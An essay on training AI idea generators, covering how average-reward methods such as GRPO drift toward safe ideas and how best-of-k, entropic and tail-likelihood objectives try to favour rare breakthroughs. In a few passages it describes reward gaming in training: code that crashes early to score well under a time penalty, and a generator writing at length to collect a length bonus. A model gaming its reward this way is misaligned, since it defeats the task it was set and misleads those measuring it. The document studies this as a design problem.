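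Chen and colleagues argue that pass@256, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, falls because training continues on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the estimated pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can't noticeably improve pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on the solutions it already favours. On two difficult benchmarks, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised average accuracy from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

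Updating the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed raised pass@256 above its original level on difficult benchmarks. The final method gives most weight to those problems and excludes the ones the model already solves regularly. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, while GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. The competition has only 30 problems, so these changes are a gain of three problems and a loss of two. On the larger OlympiadBench test, the new method kept pass@256 at 78.5%, but its single-attempt accuracy was 37.1%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO.

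Longer or better-organised training may also expand what a model can do. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training narrows the range at first and can widen it later, once the model starts exploring less likely solutions. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that training in stages let a model solve every problem in one family of programming puzzles. According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), training can improve a model's basic skills until the model can combine them into solutions the original lacked.

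The disagreement is partly about which problems researchers test. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that training mostly makes a model more consistent on problems it can already solve, but may create new abilities near the edge of what it can do. Yue and colleagues' results show that a model's average score can rise while the range of problems it can solve shrinks, but they don't establish a permanent limit on reinforcement learning, especially since their models were small by current standards.

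Losing the ability to produce some types of answer could be more serious for an idea generator than for a model that solves mathematics problems. A model that can no longer solve one of a hundred equally valuable problems loses 1% of the total value, but an idea generator that stops producing the type of idea that includes the next Transformer may lose most of it. Mathematics benchmarks can't measure this difference because they count every correct answer equally.

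### Scientists under two kinds of funding

Human researchers respond similarly to short evaluation cycles. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared life scientists funded under two American systems. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private foundation, tolerated early failure, rewarded long-term success and gave its investigators great freedom to change direction. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder, had short review cycles and deliverables set in advance, and were difficult to renew if a project failed.

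HHMI chose scientists who were already exceptional, so a simple comparison would be unfair. Azoulay and colleagues instead compared its investigators with similarly accomplished NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes. They gave more weight to the prize winners whose records most resembled those of HHMI investigators, then compared how each group's output changed after the HHMI appointments.

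HHMI support increased a scientist's total number of papers by an estimated 39% and the number in the top 1% of citations by an estimated 96%. HHMI investigators also began to explore new topics. They published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited earlier work, after adjusting for age.

The main objection is that HHMI may have recognised promise not yet visible in a scientist's record. Weighting by past achievements can't correct for that, and the chosen scientists might have produced more breakthroughs under any funding. Azoulay and colleagues cite the additional failures as evidence against this explanation, because scientists who were simply improving should have failed less.

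The increase in poorly cited papers is weaker evidence of risk-taking than it first appears, because if total output rose by 39% and poorly cited papers by 35%, their share hardly changed. The share of top papers rose by about 40%. Scientists who took more risks and had better ideas could produce this pattern, but so could scientists who were improving and publishing more of everything. The change of topics is better evidence that the funding affected their choices, although a promising scientist might have changed topics anyway. HHMI's prestige could also have attracted citations.

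People and models drift toward safe ideas for different reasons. A scientist facing a strict review can foresee that 20 bold ideas have a 90% chance of producing nothing, and may choose safe projects to protect a career. GRPO shifts toward safe ideas without any foresight, because it reduces the probability of bold ideas after they fail. HHMI changed several conditions at once, so we can't tell from the study whether longer evaluation would have been enough without the extra freedom. In GRPO, longer evaluation can be separated from extra freedom. Evaluating more bold ideas before each update makes a breakthrough more likely to appear in the group, but the breakthrough's advantage still can't exceed √(G − 1).

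## What happened when a model was trained on the results of its own research ideas

The evidence so far that training can favour safe ideas comes from calculations, mathematics problems and human scientists. Si and colleagues tested this more directly by training a language model on the results of its own research ideas. The average reward rose, but the best ideas did not improve. Either the drift described in the previous section or the way they scored the ideas would produce this result, and their figures suggest that the scoring explains much of it.

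They ran the ideas because opinions had predicted results poorly. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea written by either an expert or a language model. Before the work began, reviewers rated the expected effectiveness of the model's ideas at 6.0 out of 10 and the experts' at 4.8. After seeing the results, reviewers gave the model's ideas 4.1 and the experts' 4.8. The final difference could be due to chance, but the scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than those for the experts' ideas.

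### The average rose and the best did not

The idea generator was Qwen3-30B, an open model, and it was trained with standard GRPO. Each task had a single prompt, so GRPO compared safe and ambitious ideas within the same group. The reward was accuracy on the mathematics task and 1 divided by the loss on the pretraining task. Failed runs received 0.

| | Mathematics | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per round | 256 | 128 |
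| Rounds of training | 40 | 68 |
| Average reward at the start | 0.253 | 0.194 |
| Average reward at the end | 0.343 | 0.246 |
| Reward for the unchanged baseline code | 0.480 | 0.307 |
| Trend in the best idea of each round | none | none |

The generator produced about 10,000 mathematics ideas and 8,700 pretraining ideas in total. The best reward fluctuated from round to round on both tasks, with no clear upward trend.

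On the pretraining task, the ideas also became much less varied. Two simple changes accounted for 51 of the 128 ideas in a round at the start and 119 of 128 by the end. One replaced the network's normalization method, RMSNorm, with a similar one, LayerNorm. The other averaged the model's weights over several points in training.

Averaging weights was part of the best recipe that Si and colleagues found by another method. But only 9 ideas per round were now about anything else, down from 77. If 1 in 200 of those other ideas were a breakthrough, the chance of finding at least one in a round would have fallen from 32% to 4%.

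The generator's reasoning traces, the text it writes before stating an idea, also became shorter on both tasks. Training on mathematics problems often lengthens them. In the first 20 rounds, ideas from the longest traces ran successfully less often than ideas from the shortest ones. Si and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning led to more complicated ideas, which failed more often, so training discouraged both.

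### How the reward flattened success

Using the reciprocal of the loss as the reward makes a large research success look small. In a separate evolutionary search, Si and colleagues found a recipe that reduced the loss from 3.255 to 3.141. On the hardware used for the nanoGPT speedrun, it reached the target loss in 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 minutes for the baseline. The recipe nearly halved the training time but raised the reward by only 3.6%, from 0.307 to 0.318.

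A failed run, by contrast, loses the entire reward. If an idea this good has a probability p of running, its expected reward is p/3.141. A trivial change that always runs and has no effect earns 1/3.255. The better idea therefore has the lower expected reward whenever

p < 3.141/3.255, or about 96.5%.

Few complicated ideas are that reliable. On this task, 90% of Claude-4.5-Sonnet's ideas ran when the same model wrote the code, and 78% ran when GPT-5 wrote it. If the reward had been the speedup over the baseline, the recipe would have earned 1.82 and the trivial change 1, so the recipe would have been worth proposing at any success rate above 55%.

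GRPO doesn't restore the lost difference. Suppose 80 of 128 ideas run and match the baseline, 47 fail, and one is as good as the 3.141 recipe. The average reward is then about 0.194, as it was at the start of training. GRPO then gives the ideas these scores:

| Idea | Reward | GRPO score |
|---|---|---|
| Failed run | 0 | −1.31 |
| Runs and matches the baseline | 0.307 | +0.76 |
| Nearly halves training time | 0.318 | +0.84 |

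Training would reinforce the excellent idea only about 10% more than a change that did nothing. Its score is also far below 11.3, the maximum for a lone breakthrough in a group of this size.

The mathematics task is a useful check because accuracy is a less compressed measure. The best recipe from the search reached 69.4% accuracy, a reward 45% above the baseline's, so it was worth proposing if it ran successfully more than 69% of the time. Complicated ideas could still fall below that rate, since GPT-5 could run only 42% of Claude-4.5-Sonnet's ideas on this task. But the best recipe was simple: it removed two parts of the baseline's GRPO algorithm and tuned the settings carefully. A flattened reward and the risk of failure therefore can't fully explain why the generator's best mathematics ideas did not improve.

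### Learning to avoid failure

Both final average rewards were lower than the baseline, which is the reward for leaving the code unchanged. If every idea that ran had matched the baseline, the averages would mean that the share of ideas that ran rose from 63% to 80% for pretraining and from 53% to 71% for mathematics. Fewer failed runs could therefore explain the whole increase in both averages, even if no idea improved on the baseline.

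Si and colleagues also express the pretraining result as a fall in average loss from 5.150 to 4.066. These figures are the reciprocals of the average rewards, which count failed runs as zeros, so they don't describe the loss of a typical trained model. Much of the apparent improvement could come from fewer runs failing.

The generator may also have learned to avoid changes that run but damage training. Such changes were common in the evolutionary search, where GPT-5's new methods had an average loss of 3.894, far worse than the baseline. It is hard to separate this from learning to avoid changes that fail to run using average rewards alone. But improvements on the baseline can explain very little of the 27% rise in the average pretraining reward, because even the best recipe's reward in the search was only 3.6% higher than the baseline's.

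This makes the experiment good evidence that training on average reward can concentrate a generator on safe ideas. It is much weaker evidence about heavy tails, because the pretraining reward had almost no upper tail, so an idea could lose all its reward by failing but gain very little by succeeding. In the running example, training drifts away from bold ideas even though they have the higher average reward. In the pretraining experiment, safe ideas probably had the higher average reward, so even a perfect learner would have chosen them.

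It is therefore still unclear whether GRPO would abandon bold ideas that actually earn more on average. A better test would reward ideas in proportion to their value and repair coding errors before scoring them. Si and colleagues mention other possible causes, including a lack of variety in the original model. The two simple changes made up 40% of its ideas about pretraining before GRPO training.

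They also tried three remedies on the mathematics task:

- **Showing earlier results.** They added ideas and results from the previous round to the prompt, which brought no clear improvement.
- **Rewarding length.** They added up to 0.3 to the reward for longer output. The reasoning traces stopped shrinking, but the total reward did not rise. The bonus could exceed the average reward for accuracy, which was 0.253 at the start, so the generator could gain more from writing at length than from having better ideas.
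- **Penalizing repetition.** They subtracted a penalty for sharing words with ideas from the previous round. The similarity between rounds stayed steady, and accuracy rose about as much as it had without the penalty.

They stopped all three attempts early, so these results don't rule out that longer training would have helped.

### A search that keeps its winners

The evolutionary search left the model's weights unchanged and kept a record of past results. In the first round, the model wrote a batch of new ideas. In each later round, it wrote variants combining ideas that had beaten the baseline, as well as ideas meant to be completely different from a random sample of earlier ones. The split between the two started even and gradually shifted toward variants.

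| | Mathematics, accuracy | Pretraining, time to target loss |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Evolutionary search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The human mathematics result came from a student in a Stanford course that assigned the same task. The human pretraining result was the speedrun record in December 2025, after many people had built on each other's work for more than a year.

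The search used 500 ideas for mathematics and 800 for pretraining, less than a tenth of the number used in reinforcement learning. It suits rare successes because a failed idea uses up only one experiment, while a successful one can influence every later round. The flattened reward also does less harm, because the search only has to identify which ideas beat the baseline, and taking the reciprocal of the loss doesn't change that.

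But the comparison with reinforcement learning isn't a fair test of the two methods, because the search used GPT-5, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and Claude-4.5-Opus, which were much stronger models than Qwen3-30B. A fairer comparison had GPT-5 generate the same number of pretraining ideas with and without the search. After the first round, the search did clearly better than sampling independent ideas and keeping the best, so building on earlier results helped. However, only Claude-4.5-Opus kept improving over the ten rounds, while the other two models levelled off early. The model also learns nothing permanent from a search, so a new task starts with an empty record.

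The search results also show how the average and the best can favour different kinds of ideas. Si and colleagues separated ideas that only changed existing settings from those that required new methods. On the pretraining task, where a lower loss is better, the results were:

| Model | Settings, average loss | Settings, best loss | New methods, average loss | New methods, best loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
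| GPT-5 | 3.254 | 3.195 | 3.894 | 3.170 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 3.251 | 3.208 | 3.679 | 3.208 |
| Claude-4.5-Opus | 3.329 | 3.147 | 3.419 | 3.141 |

New methods had a worse average than changes to settings for every model, but their best result was as good or better. A learner optimizing for the average would therefore stick to changing settings. However, the models also proposed many more new methods, which gave new methods more chances to produce an outlier. Claude-4.5-Opus's best result was 3.147 from about 70 changes to settings and 3.141 from about 730 new methods. The table is therefore weak evidence that a new method is more likely than a change of settings to be a breakthrough.

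### Rewarding improvement instead of a working run

Later experiments changed the reward, and the best results improved in some of them. In *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave an idea a reward of 1 if it improved the current solution and 0 if it failed to run or ran without improving anything, so training did not favor harmless changes.

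Researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 1,000 situations from ten data-science competitions, then tested it on 51 other competitions. Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote the code and could ask Qwen3-8B for ideas. On a scale based on human results, the average of three attempts rose from 53.2 to 58.4, and the best of three rose from 56.6 to 63.1.

This shows that training on execution results can improve the best results. But three attempts is a small number. In the mathematics experiments by Yue and colleagues, untrained models overtook trained ones only after tens or hundreds of attempts. The reward also ignored the size of an improvement. After training, the share of ideas about preparing data and designing input features rose from 27% to 37%, while the share about model architecture fell from 28.5% to 25.3%. Ideas about data and features more often produced some improvement, but a generator trained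 this way would move away from architecture even if architecture ideas produced the rare large gains.

Another option is to base the reward on the time needed to reach the target loss, which avoids the compression caused by the reciprocal. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026) did this with a 4-billion-parameter model on the nanoGPT speedrun. The method also penalizes each idea for the time its experiment takes. Given the same total time, it pushed the loss 85.7% further below the target than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

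Once the score penalized running time, code that crashed on its first line could score better than an honest attempt because it used almost no time. Tian and Yang therefore counted every failure as using the full time limit and added a large penalty. This removes the advantage of crashing early but further discourages ideas that are hard to implement. Their main measure was an average over many attempts, so it can't show whether the best ideas improved.

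### Ideas can narrow without failed runs

Narrowing can also happen without failed runs. *REI* (Zou, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained idea generators on the histories of software projects, which record the changes people made and how well those changes worked. A separate judge model, trained on both successes and failures, then supplied the rewards for GRPO. This stage did not run any ideas, so coding errors could not produce zero rewards.

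The generator still concentrated on a few families of methods. On a benchmark built from speedrun records, the most common family made up 42% of ideas before GRPO and 62% after. More accurate judges made this worse, with that share rising from 49% to 59% to 63% as the judge's accuracy at comparing two ideas rose from 55% to 67% to 83%. So a noisy reward doesn't explain the narrowing, and a better judge alone is unlikely to prevent it.

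Most of the change didn't show up in measures based on wording, which moved by only 2% to 8% during training, while measures based on families of methods moved by 18% to 29%. This may be why Si and colleagues' penalty for shared words failed, since a generator can describe the same method in many ways.

Zou and colleagues countered the narrowing by labelling each idea with its family and lowering the rewards for ideas from families that usually score well. They exempted the best idea from each family in a group, so a breakthrough would keep its full reward. On the speedrun benchmark, the most common family's share of ideas fell to 34%. In real tests on an online shopping system, the chance that at least one of the top three ideas reduced the loss rose from 79% to 83%.

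That gain is modest, and it doesn't reflect how large each improvement was. The correction also makes sense only if a family's high average is mostly an unfair advantage. In the running example, bold ideas have the higher average because they are more valuable, so a correction based on true averages would lower the reward for every bold idea except the best one in each group.

### Training on predicted gains

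The strongest positive result comes from *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (October 2026), in which Lin, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to the design and training of language models. They estimated that running all 25,600 proposals in a typical training setup could cost over $16 million, so they had GPT-6 Sol predict how much each proposal would improve on a baseline, using records of real experiments. The main version of their method needed only 200 real runs.

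Several features of the reward could help preserve variety. It measured improvement over a baseline, added a bonus for approaches uncommon in the group, and ranked repeated ideas below all other valid ones. Like Dr. GRPO, the algorithm did not divide by the group's standard deviation. But Lin and colleagues capped large rewards, which limits the advantage of an exceptional idea.

They then tested the generator with real training runs, taking four proposals for each situation. In the next table, positive numbers mean lower prediction error than the baseline. The first and third rows are in thousandths of a bit per byte of text, and the second is in hundredths of a nat per token, another unit of prediction error.

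| Test | Average of four, before and after training | Best of four, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Models that write one token at a time | −7.9 to 17.1 | 11.4 to 23.4 |
| Diffusion models, which refine many tokens together | −4.2 to 7.1 | 5.9 to 9.9 |
| Qwen3 models, in a version that excluded them from training | 3.5 to 53.7 | 31.4 to 86.7 |

The average and best results improved in every test. In the first two, the difference between them shrank by about two thirds, so the untrained generator might catch up with the trained one if both made many more proposals. In the Qwen3 test, the difference grew slightly, so the results don't show a general loss of range. Lin and colleagues used a newer model, many tasks and a different reward, so it isn't clear which of these changes made training more successful than in Si and colleagues' work.

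Training on predicted rewards can also narrow the range of proposals. When the predictor relied only on its original 100 records, its accuracy at ranking pairs of proposals fell from 72% to 37%, worse than guessing, as the generator changed. It greatly overrated one change to an optimizer, and the share of proposals containing that change rose from 30% to 79% on the affected tasks. In the main version, Lin and colleagues avoided this by regularly running the proposals with the highest predictions and adding the results to the records, and the share fell to 8%.

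Checking the highest predictions worked better than checking random proposals, with a best-of-four result of 23.4 compared with 18.6. But it can correct only overestimates. If the predictor gives a future breakthrough a low score because nothing like it appears in the records, the laboratory won't test it, and the generator will learn to stop proposing it.

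## Training for the best result instead of the average

Si and colleagues trained their generator on the average reward of its ideas, but a laboratory often needs only the best ones. Several training methods target the best result instead. They change which ideas a generator should produce, and some also reduce the drift toward safe ideas when bold ideas are better on average.

### When only the winner counts

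If a laboratory can adopt every good idea and the gains add up, the average is the right target, because the total payoff of 100 ideas is 100 times their average. Companies that run many separate A/B tests are close to this case. The best result is the right target when the laboratory can use only one of the ideas, as with the architecture of the next large model or the code for one operation on a graphics processor.

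In the running example, training for the best result and training for the average both favour bold ideas. If a bold idea succeeded only once in 1,000 attempts, its average payoff would be 0.5, and only training for the best result would still favour it.

| 100 ideas | Expected total payoff | Expected best payoff |
|---|---|---|
| All safe | 100 | 1 |
| All bold | 50 | 47.6 |
| 99 bold and one safe | 50.5 | 48.1 |

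The last row shows that variety has some value when only the best result counts. Replacing one bold idea with a safe one barely reduces the chance of a breakthrough, and the safe idea still yields 1 if all the others fail.

With three or more attempts, bold ideas have a higher expected best payoff than safe ones, but with only two attempts the two are almost equal. A laboratory that can run only a few experiments therefore has less reason to train for the best result.

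Most research lies between the two cases. A laboratory may choose one architecture but adopt dozens of improvements to its training data, so it could reasonably use different targets for architecture research and data research.

### Bandits that seek the largest single reward

In an ordinary bandit problem, the goal is to maximize the total reward. *Extreme bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, 2026; first appeared in 2014) studies the case where only the largest single reward counts. One example is searching a network for a compromised computer, which a sudden burst of connections may reveal.

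They measure failure by extreme regret. This is the expected best reward from always using the best source, minus the expected best reward the learner finds. For a Pareto distribution with smallest value u and a tail index α above 1, the expected best of a large number n of results is about

u × n^(1/α) × Γ(1 − 1/α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A source with a lower average can easily come out ahead on this measure:

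| Kind of idea | Smallest payoff | Tail index α | Average payoff | Expected best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin-tailed | 2 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Heavy-tailed | 0.5 | 1.31 | 2.1 | 375 |

An ordinary bandit algorithm would settle on the thin-tailed kind. Carpentier and Valko's algorithm, ExtremeHunter, first tries every source a minimum number of times. It then estimates the index and scale of each tail, adds a margin for uncertainty, and chooses the source with the highest plausible value for the best of n samples. Carpentier and Valko prove that the algorithm's regret becomes negligible compared with the best achievable reward as n grows. The guarantee is stronger when the best source has a heavier tail, because that source is easier to recognise.

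The guarantee holds only if the tail index is above 1, which excludes drug earnings, for which Sornette's estimate is 2/3. The learner must also know in advance roughly how closely the payoffs follow a power law, which can't be learned from any amount of data. A bold idea whose payoff is either 0 or 500 doesn't fit the power-law assumption at all.

*Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits* (2022) takes a simpler approach. It splits each source's results into equal batches, finds the best result in each batch, and compares sources by the median or another quantile of these values. A single lucky result can then affect only one batch, but small batches also hide real breakthroughs, as they do with median-of-means. *Extreme Bandits using Robust Statistics* (2021) also avoids assuming a particular distribution, since a search's results may have light or heavy tails.

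A laboratory could use these algorithms to divide its experiments between a few kinds of ideas. Training a generator also requires a rule for updating it from each group of results.

### Learning only from the top of the group

Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019), in *Deep symbolic regression*, trained a neural network to write mathematical formulas that fit a dataset. Only the best formula mattered, but standard reinforcement learning raises the average. They call this mismatch the "expectation problem", and they address it by maximising the average reward of the top fraction ε of the network's outputs:

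J = E[R | R ≥ R_ε],

where R is the reward and R_ε is the level that only the top fraction reaches. Outputs below this level have no effect on the objective, however bad they are. The gradient weights each output in the top fraction by how far its reward exceeds R_ε.

This removes the drift in a simple case. Suppose a group has eight safe ideas and eight bold ones, and training uses the top quarter. If every bold idea fails, the threshold is 1. The safe ideas only equal the threshold, so their weight is 0 and nothing changes, whereas GRPO would make all eight bold ideas less likely. If one bold idea succeeds, its weight is 499 and training reinforces only that idea.

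In practice, safe ideas would get slightly different scores, and training would reinforce the higher-scoring ones. These updates would be tiny compared with the update from a breakthrough, unless the laboratory rescaled them.

Petersen and colleagues report that their system recovered known formulas more often than several others, including Eureqa, a leading commercial program. But they compared whole systems, so the results don't show how much the objective contributed. They also note a requirement of some earlier methods, which kept a list of the best outputs and trained the model to imitate them: each output must earn the same reward every time. That is a problem for research, where an idea can enter the list through one lucky run.

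### Training directly on Best-of-k

Walder and Karkhanis avoid a fixed cutoff by considering every possible subset of k results from a larger group. One version of their method credits each idea with the amount it raises the best result in a subset, averaged over all the subsets. This version gave the least noisy updates in a small test.

With the same 16 ideas and k = 10, every subset of 10 contains at least two safe ideas. Removing one of them doesn't lower the subset's best result, so safe ideas earn no credit. If all the bold ideas fail, every credit is 0 and the model doesn't change. If one succeeds, it earns a credit of about 312 and the others earn 0. With k = 2, a safe idea would earn a small credit each time it was paired with a failure, so some of the drift would return.

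A larger k also justifies more risk. Walder and Karkhanis illustrate this with a reward that rises as a number approaches 1 and drops to 0 above 1. The model chooses where to aim, but its attempts scatter around that point. It should aim well below 1 if only one attempt counts, but closer to 1 if the best of many counts, because failed attempts don't lower the best reward.

Their results on mathematics problems show the downside of this. The table gives the share of problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts.

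| Model | k used in training | One attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 1 | 22.2% | 42.6% |
| Gemma2-9B | 8 | 20.7% | 48.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 1 | 51.2% | 56.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 8 | 48.6% | 61.9% |

Training with k = 8 raised the 16-attempt score by five or six percentage points and lowered the single-attempt score by two or three. Walder and Karkhanis found that gradually changing k during training could improve both scores.

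*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) argues that their formulas can overestimate advantages. In the example above, no idea gets negative credit, so the average credit is above zero. The paper proposes an estimate with an expected value of zero, which should make training more stable.

### Weights that grow exponentially

Another option is to count every result but give large rewards exponentially more weight. The entropic objective does this:

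J = log E[exp(βR)].

The number β (beta) sets how strongly training favours large rewards. When β is small, J/β is close to the average reward plus β/2 times the variance, so for the same average, more variable rewards score higher. As β increases, J/β approaches the largest possible reward. The bold idea that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts scores higher than the safe idea only when β is above about 0.0025. Dividing all payoffs by 500 would raise this threshold to about 1.25, so β can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the rewards.

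Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, found it hard to choose one value of β for a whole training run, because a large β made early training unstable and a small one left almost no signal later, when improvements had shrunk. Their method, TTT-Discover, recalculates β for each group. It raises β until the weights differ from equal weights by a fixed amount, as much as they would if half the group shared all the weight.

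This adaptive rule keeps updates stable but, like GRPO, discards the size of a breakthrough. In a group of 64 ideas where 63 fail, the successful one receives about 31% of the total weight, whether its payoff is 500 or 500 million.

The rule can also bring back the drift toward safe ideas. Suppose 32 of the 64 ideas are safe and the other 32 are bold ideas that have all failed. The rule allows β to rise until the safe half has all the weight. The safe ideas then score about +1 and the bold ideas about −1, just as in GRPO. At the running example's success rate of 1 in 200, the average update would still favour safe ideas. A small fixed β avoids this problem because it gives payoffs of 1 and 0 nearly the same weight.

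A large β can also greatly increase the number of trials needed, because the objective depends so heavily on rare results that a learner must see many of them to estimate it. In *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, Essakine and Vernade (2026) prove that, in the hardest cases, the number of trials needed to find a nearly optimal strategy grows in proportion to exp(βG), where G is the largest achievable total reward. If G is 500, doubling β from 0.01 to 0.02 raises this factor from about 150 to about 22,000.

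### Tail-likelihood training

Tail-likelihood reinforcement learning, or TailRL, does not require a choice of cutoff, k or β. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, start from the chance p(τ) that an idea's reward exceeds a level τ. For rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward equals the sum of these chances over all levels, which is the integral of p(τ). TailRL maximises the integral of the logarithm instead:

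J = ∫ log p(τ) dτ, from 0 to 1.

With a logarithm, changes of the same proportion count equally. Doubling the chance of reaching one level from 0.5% to 1% is worth as much as doubling the chance of reaching another from 50% to 100%.

The link to Best-of-k follows from two facts. The best of k attempts exceeds τ with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, and Best-of-k is the integral of this probability over all levels. The logarithm of p also has a standard expansion, log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 and so on. Putting these together gives

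J = Σ (Best-of-k − 1)/k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

TailRL therefore trains on every Best-of-k at once, giving full weight to the average (Best-of-1), half weight to Best-of-2, a third to Best-of-3, and so on.

To calculate an update from real results, for each level the method divides one unit of credit equally among the ideas that exceeded that level. Suppose four ideas earn rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9.

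| Reward | Credit for levels 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.9 | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.075 |
| 0.9 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.775 |

The weights always add up to the best reward in the group, here 0.9. The best idea gets 86% of the credit, compared with 69% if credit were proportional to reward. The method then subtracts the average weight, 0.225, which makes the three weaker ideas less likely.

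In the group with eight safe and eight bold ideas, the weights for the bold ideas after this subtraction add up to −0.5 if they all fail and about +249 if one succeeds. One breakthrough therefore outweighs about 500 groups in which every bold idea fails, compared with about 60 in Dr. GRPO. Capping rewards or limiting the size of updates would remove much of this advantage.

The objectives differ in how much weight they give to a small increase in the chance of reaching a given level. If the model already reaches a level half the time, direct Best-of-10 training provides almost no incentive to reach it more often, while TailRL still provides one.

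| Objective | Weight on a level reached 1 time in 200 | Weight on a level reached half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1 | 1 |
| Best-of-10 | 9.6 | 0.02 |
| TailRL, 16 attempts per group | 15.4 | 2 |
| TailRL, unlimited attempts | 200 | 2 |

The third row shows that the group size limits how far TailRL can favour rare results. With one attempt per group, TailRL is the same as training for the average result.

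TailRL also depends on how rewards are scaled, because it treats equal differences in reward as equally important. It therefore would not undo the flattening that Si and colleagues caused by using the reciprocal of the loss.

### A code task with a safe shortcut

Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested TailRL by training a language model with 1.7 billion parameters to rewrite slow C++ programs so they ran faster. An incorrect program earned 0 and a correct one earned its speedup, so copying the original was an obvious safe option that always earned 1. Before training, 74.4% of the model's attempts were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and only 2.1% were correct and faster.

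The researchers trained the model with GRPO, RLOO and TailRL, using 16 attempts per program and the same number of training steps.

| Method | Average reward late in training | Best-of-1,024 speedup on new programs |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | just below 1 | 0.98 |
| RLOO | just below 1 | 0.96 |
| TailRL | 2.92 | 7.7 |

The models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the input program. More than 98% of their programs were correct, but even the best of 1,024 attempts was typically no faster than the original. On many programs, the untrained model's best attempt was nearly twice as fast as the original. TailRL's programs were correct less often, but many were much faster.

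TailRL's average reward was also nearly three times as high as that of GRPO and RLOO, even though those methods were meant to maximise it. The model's early rewrites usually failed, so copying looked better. Rewriting became the better option only with practice, and a model that had learned to copy got no more practice. This is a form of the hot stove effect that is missing from the running example, where the bold ideas are better from the start. Training for the best result can therefore be useful even when a laboratory cares about the average.

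The test did not include direct Best-of-k training, so it can't show that TailRL needed to combine every k. The researchers also trained all three models without the penalty often added to keep a model close to its original behaviour, and this penalty might have slowed the collapse into copying.

A large speedup did not always come from a deep idea, either. In one published example, TailRL's model made a program that compares two strings run 27 times as fast. The new version uses the same algorithm, with simpler code for reading and printing text.

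In a maze task, the researchers varied how often the model succeeded before reinforcement learning. When it initially found a shortest path often, GRPO, RLOO and TailRL performed similarly. When it succeeded at first in only about one in 4,000 attempts, TailRL learned the task with 16 attempts per maze, but GRPO and RLOO made almost no progress. With four attempts per maze, TailRL hardly improved either.

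### Starting from earlier solutions

TTT-Discover combines the entropic objective with an archive of earlier solutions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues train a language model on a single problem, with 50 rounds of 512 attempts, and keep only the best solution at the end. Each attempt can start from a solution in the archive. To choose one, the method scores each solution by the best result it has led to so far, rather than the average, and adds a bonus for solutions the model has seldom tried to improve.

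Each part was tested separately on a GPU kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a graphics processor. The fastest kernel written by a human took 1,371 microseconds.

| Training objective | Starting point for each attempt | Best runtime (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic, adaptive β | archive | 1,203 |
| Entropic, fixed β | archive | 1,484 |
| Average reward | archive | 1,986 |
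| No training | archive | 2,061 |
| Entropic, adaptive β | from scratch | 5,274 |
| Average reward | from scratch | 5,329 |
| No training | from scratch | 5,352 |

Reusing earlier solutions mattered more than the objective. Even with no training, the archive of those solutions made the best kernel 2.6 times as fast. The entropic objective cut the runtime by 42% when used with the archive, but improved the result by only about 1.5% without it. Training on the average with the archive cut the runtime by 4%. The table lists only the best kernel for each setup, so the smaller differences could be luck.

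A likely reason is that a fast kernel needs many improvements in sequence, and a model that starts from scratch must make all of them in one attempt. The archive turns one very unlikely success into a series of more likely ones. It helps less with a breakthrough that has no useful intermediate steps.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also improved the best known bound on a problem posed by Paul Erdős and beat the top human scores in two past programming contests. They did not beat the best human entry on a second type of kernel or the best known result on one of the mathematical inequalities.

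These successes are evidence more about search than about research judgment. The researchers trained a new model for each problem and did not try to make it better at other problems. An idea generator may never see the same problem twice, so it has to apply what it learns from one project to the next.

### Luck, scoring flaws and expensive experiments

With any of these objectives, the generator can't learn from a success that never occurs. If no idea in a group exceeds some level, TailRL gives that level no credit, however heavily the objective weights it. A better objective makes more use of the first breakthrough and may keep the generator from abandoning bold ideas before then, but the generator still has to produce that breakthrough.

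Training for the best result can also reward noise. Suppose one kind of idea has a true payoff of 5, measured with a standard error of 1, and another has a true payoff of 1, measured with a standard error of 5. Training for the average would correctly favour the first kind. But the best of 100 measurements will be about 7.5 for the first and 13.5 for the second, so Best-of-100 training would favour the worse kind because its measurements are less reliable. Repeating the winning experiments and rewarding only the second result would correct this, as would shrinking noisier results more.

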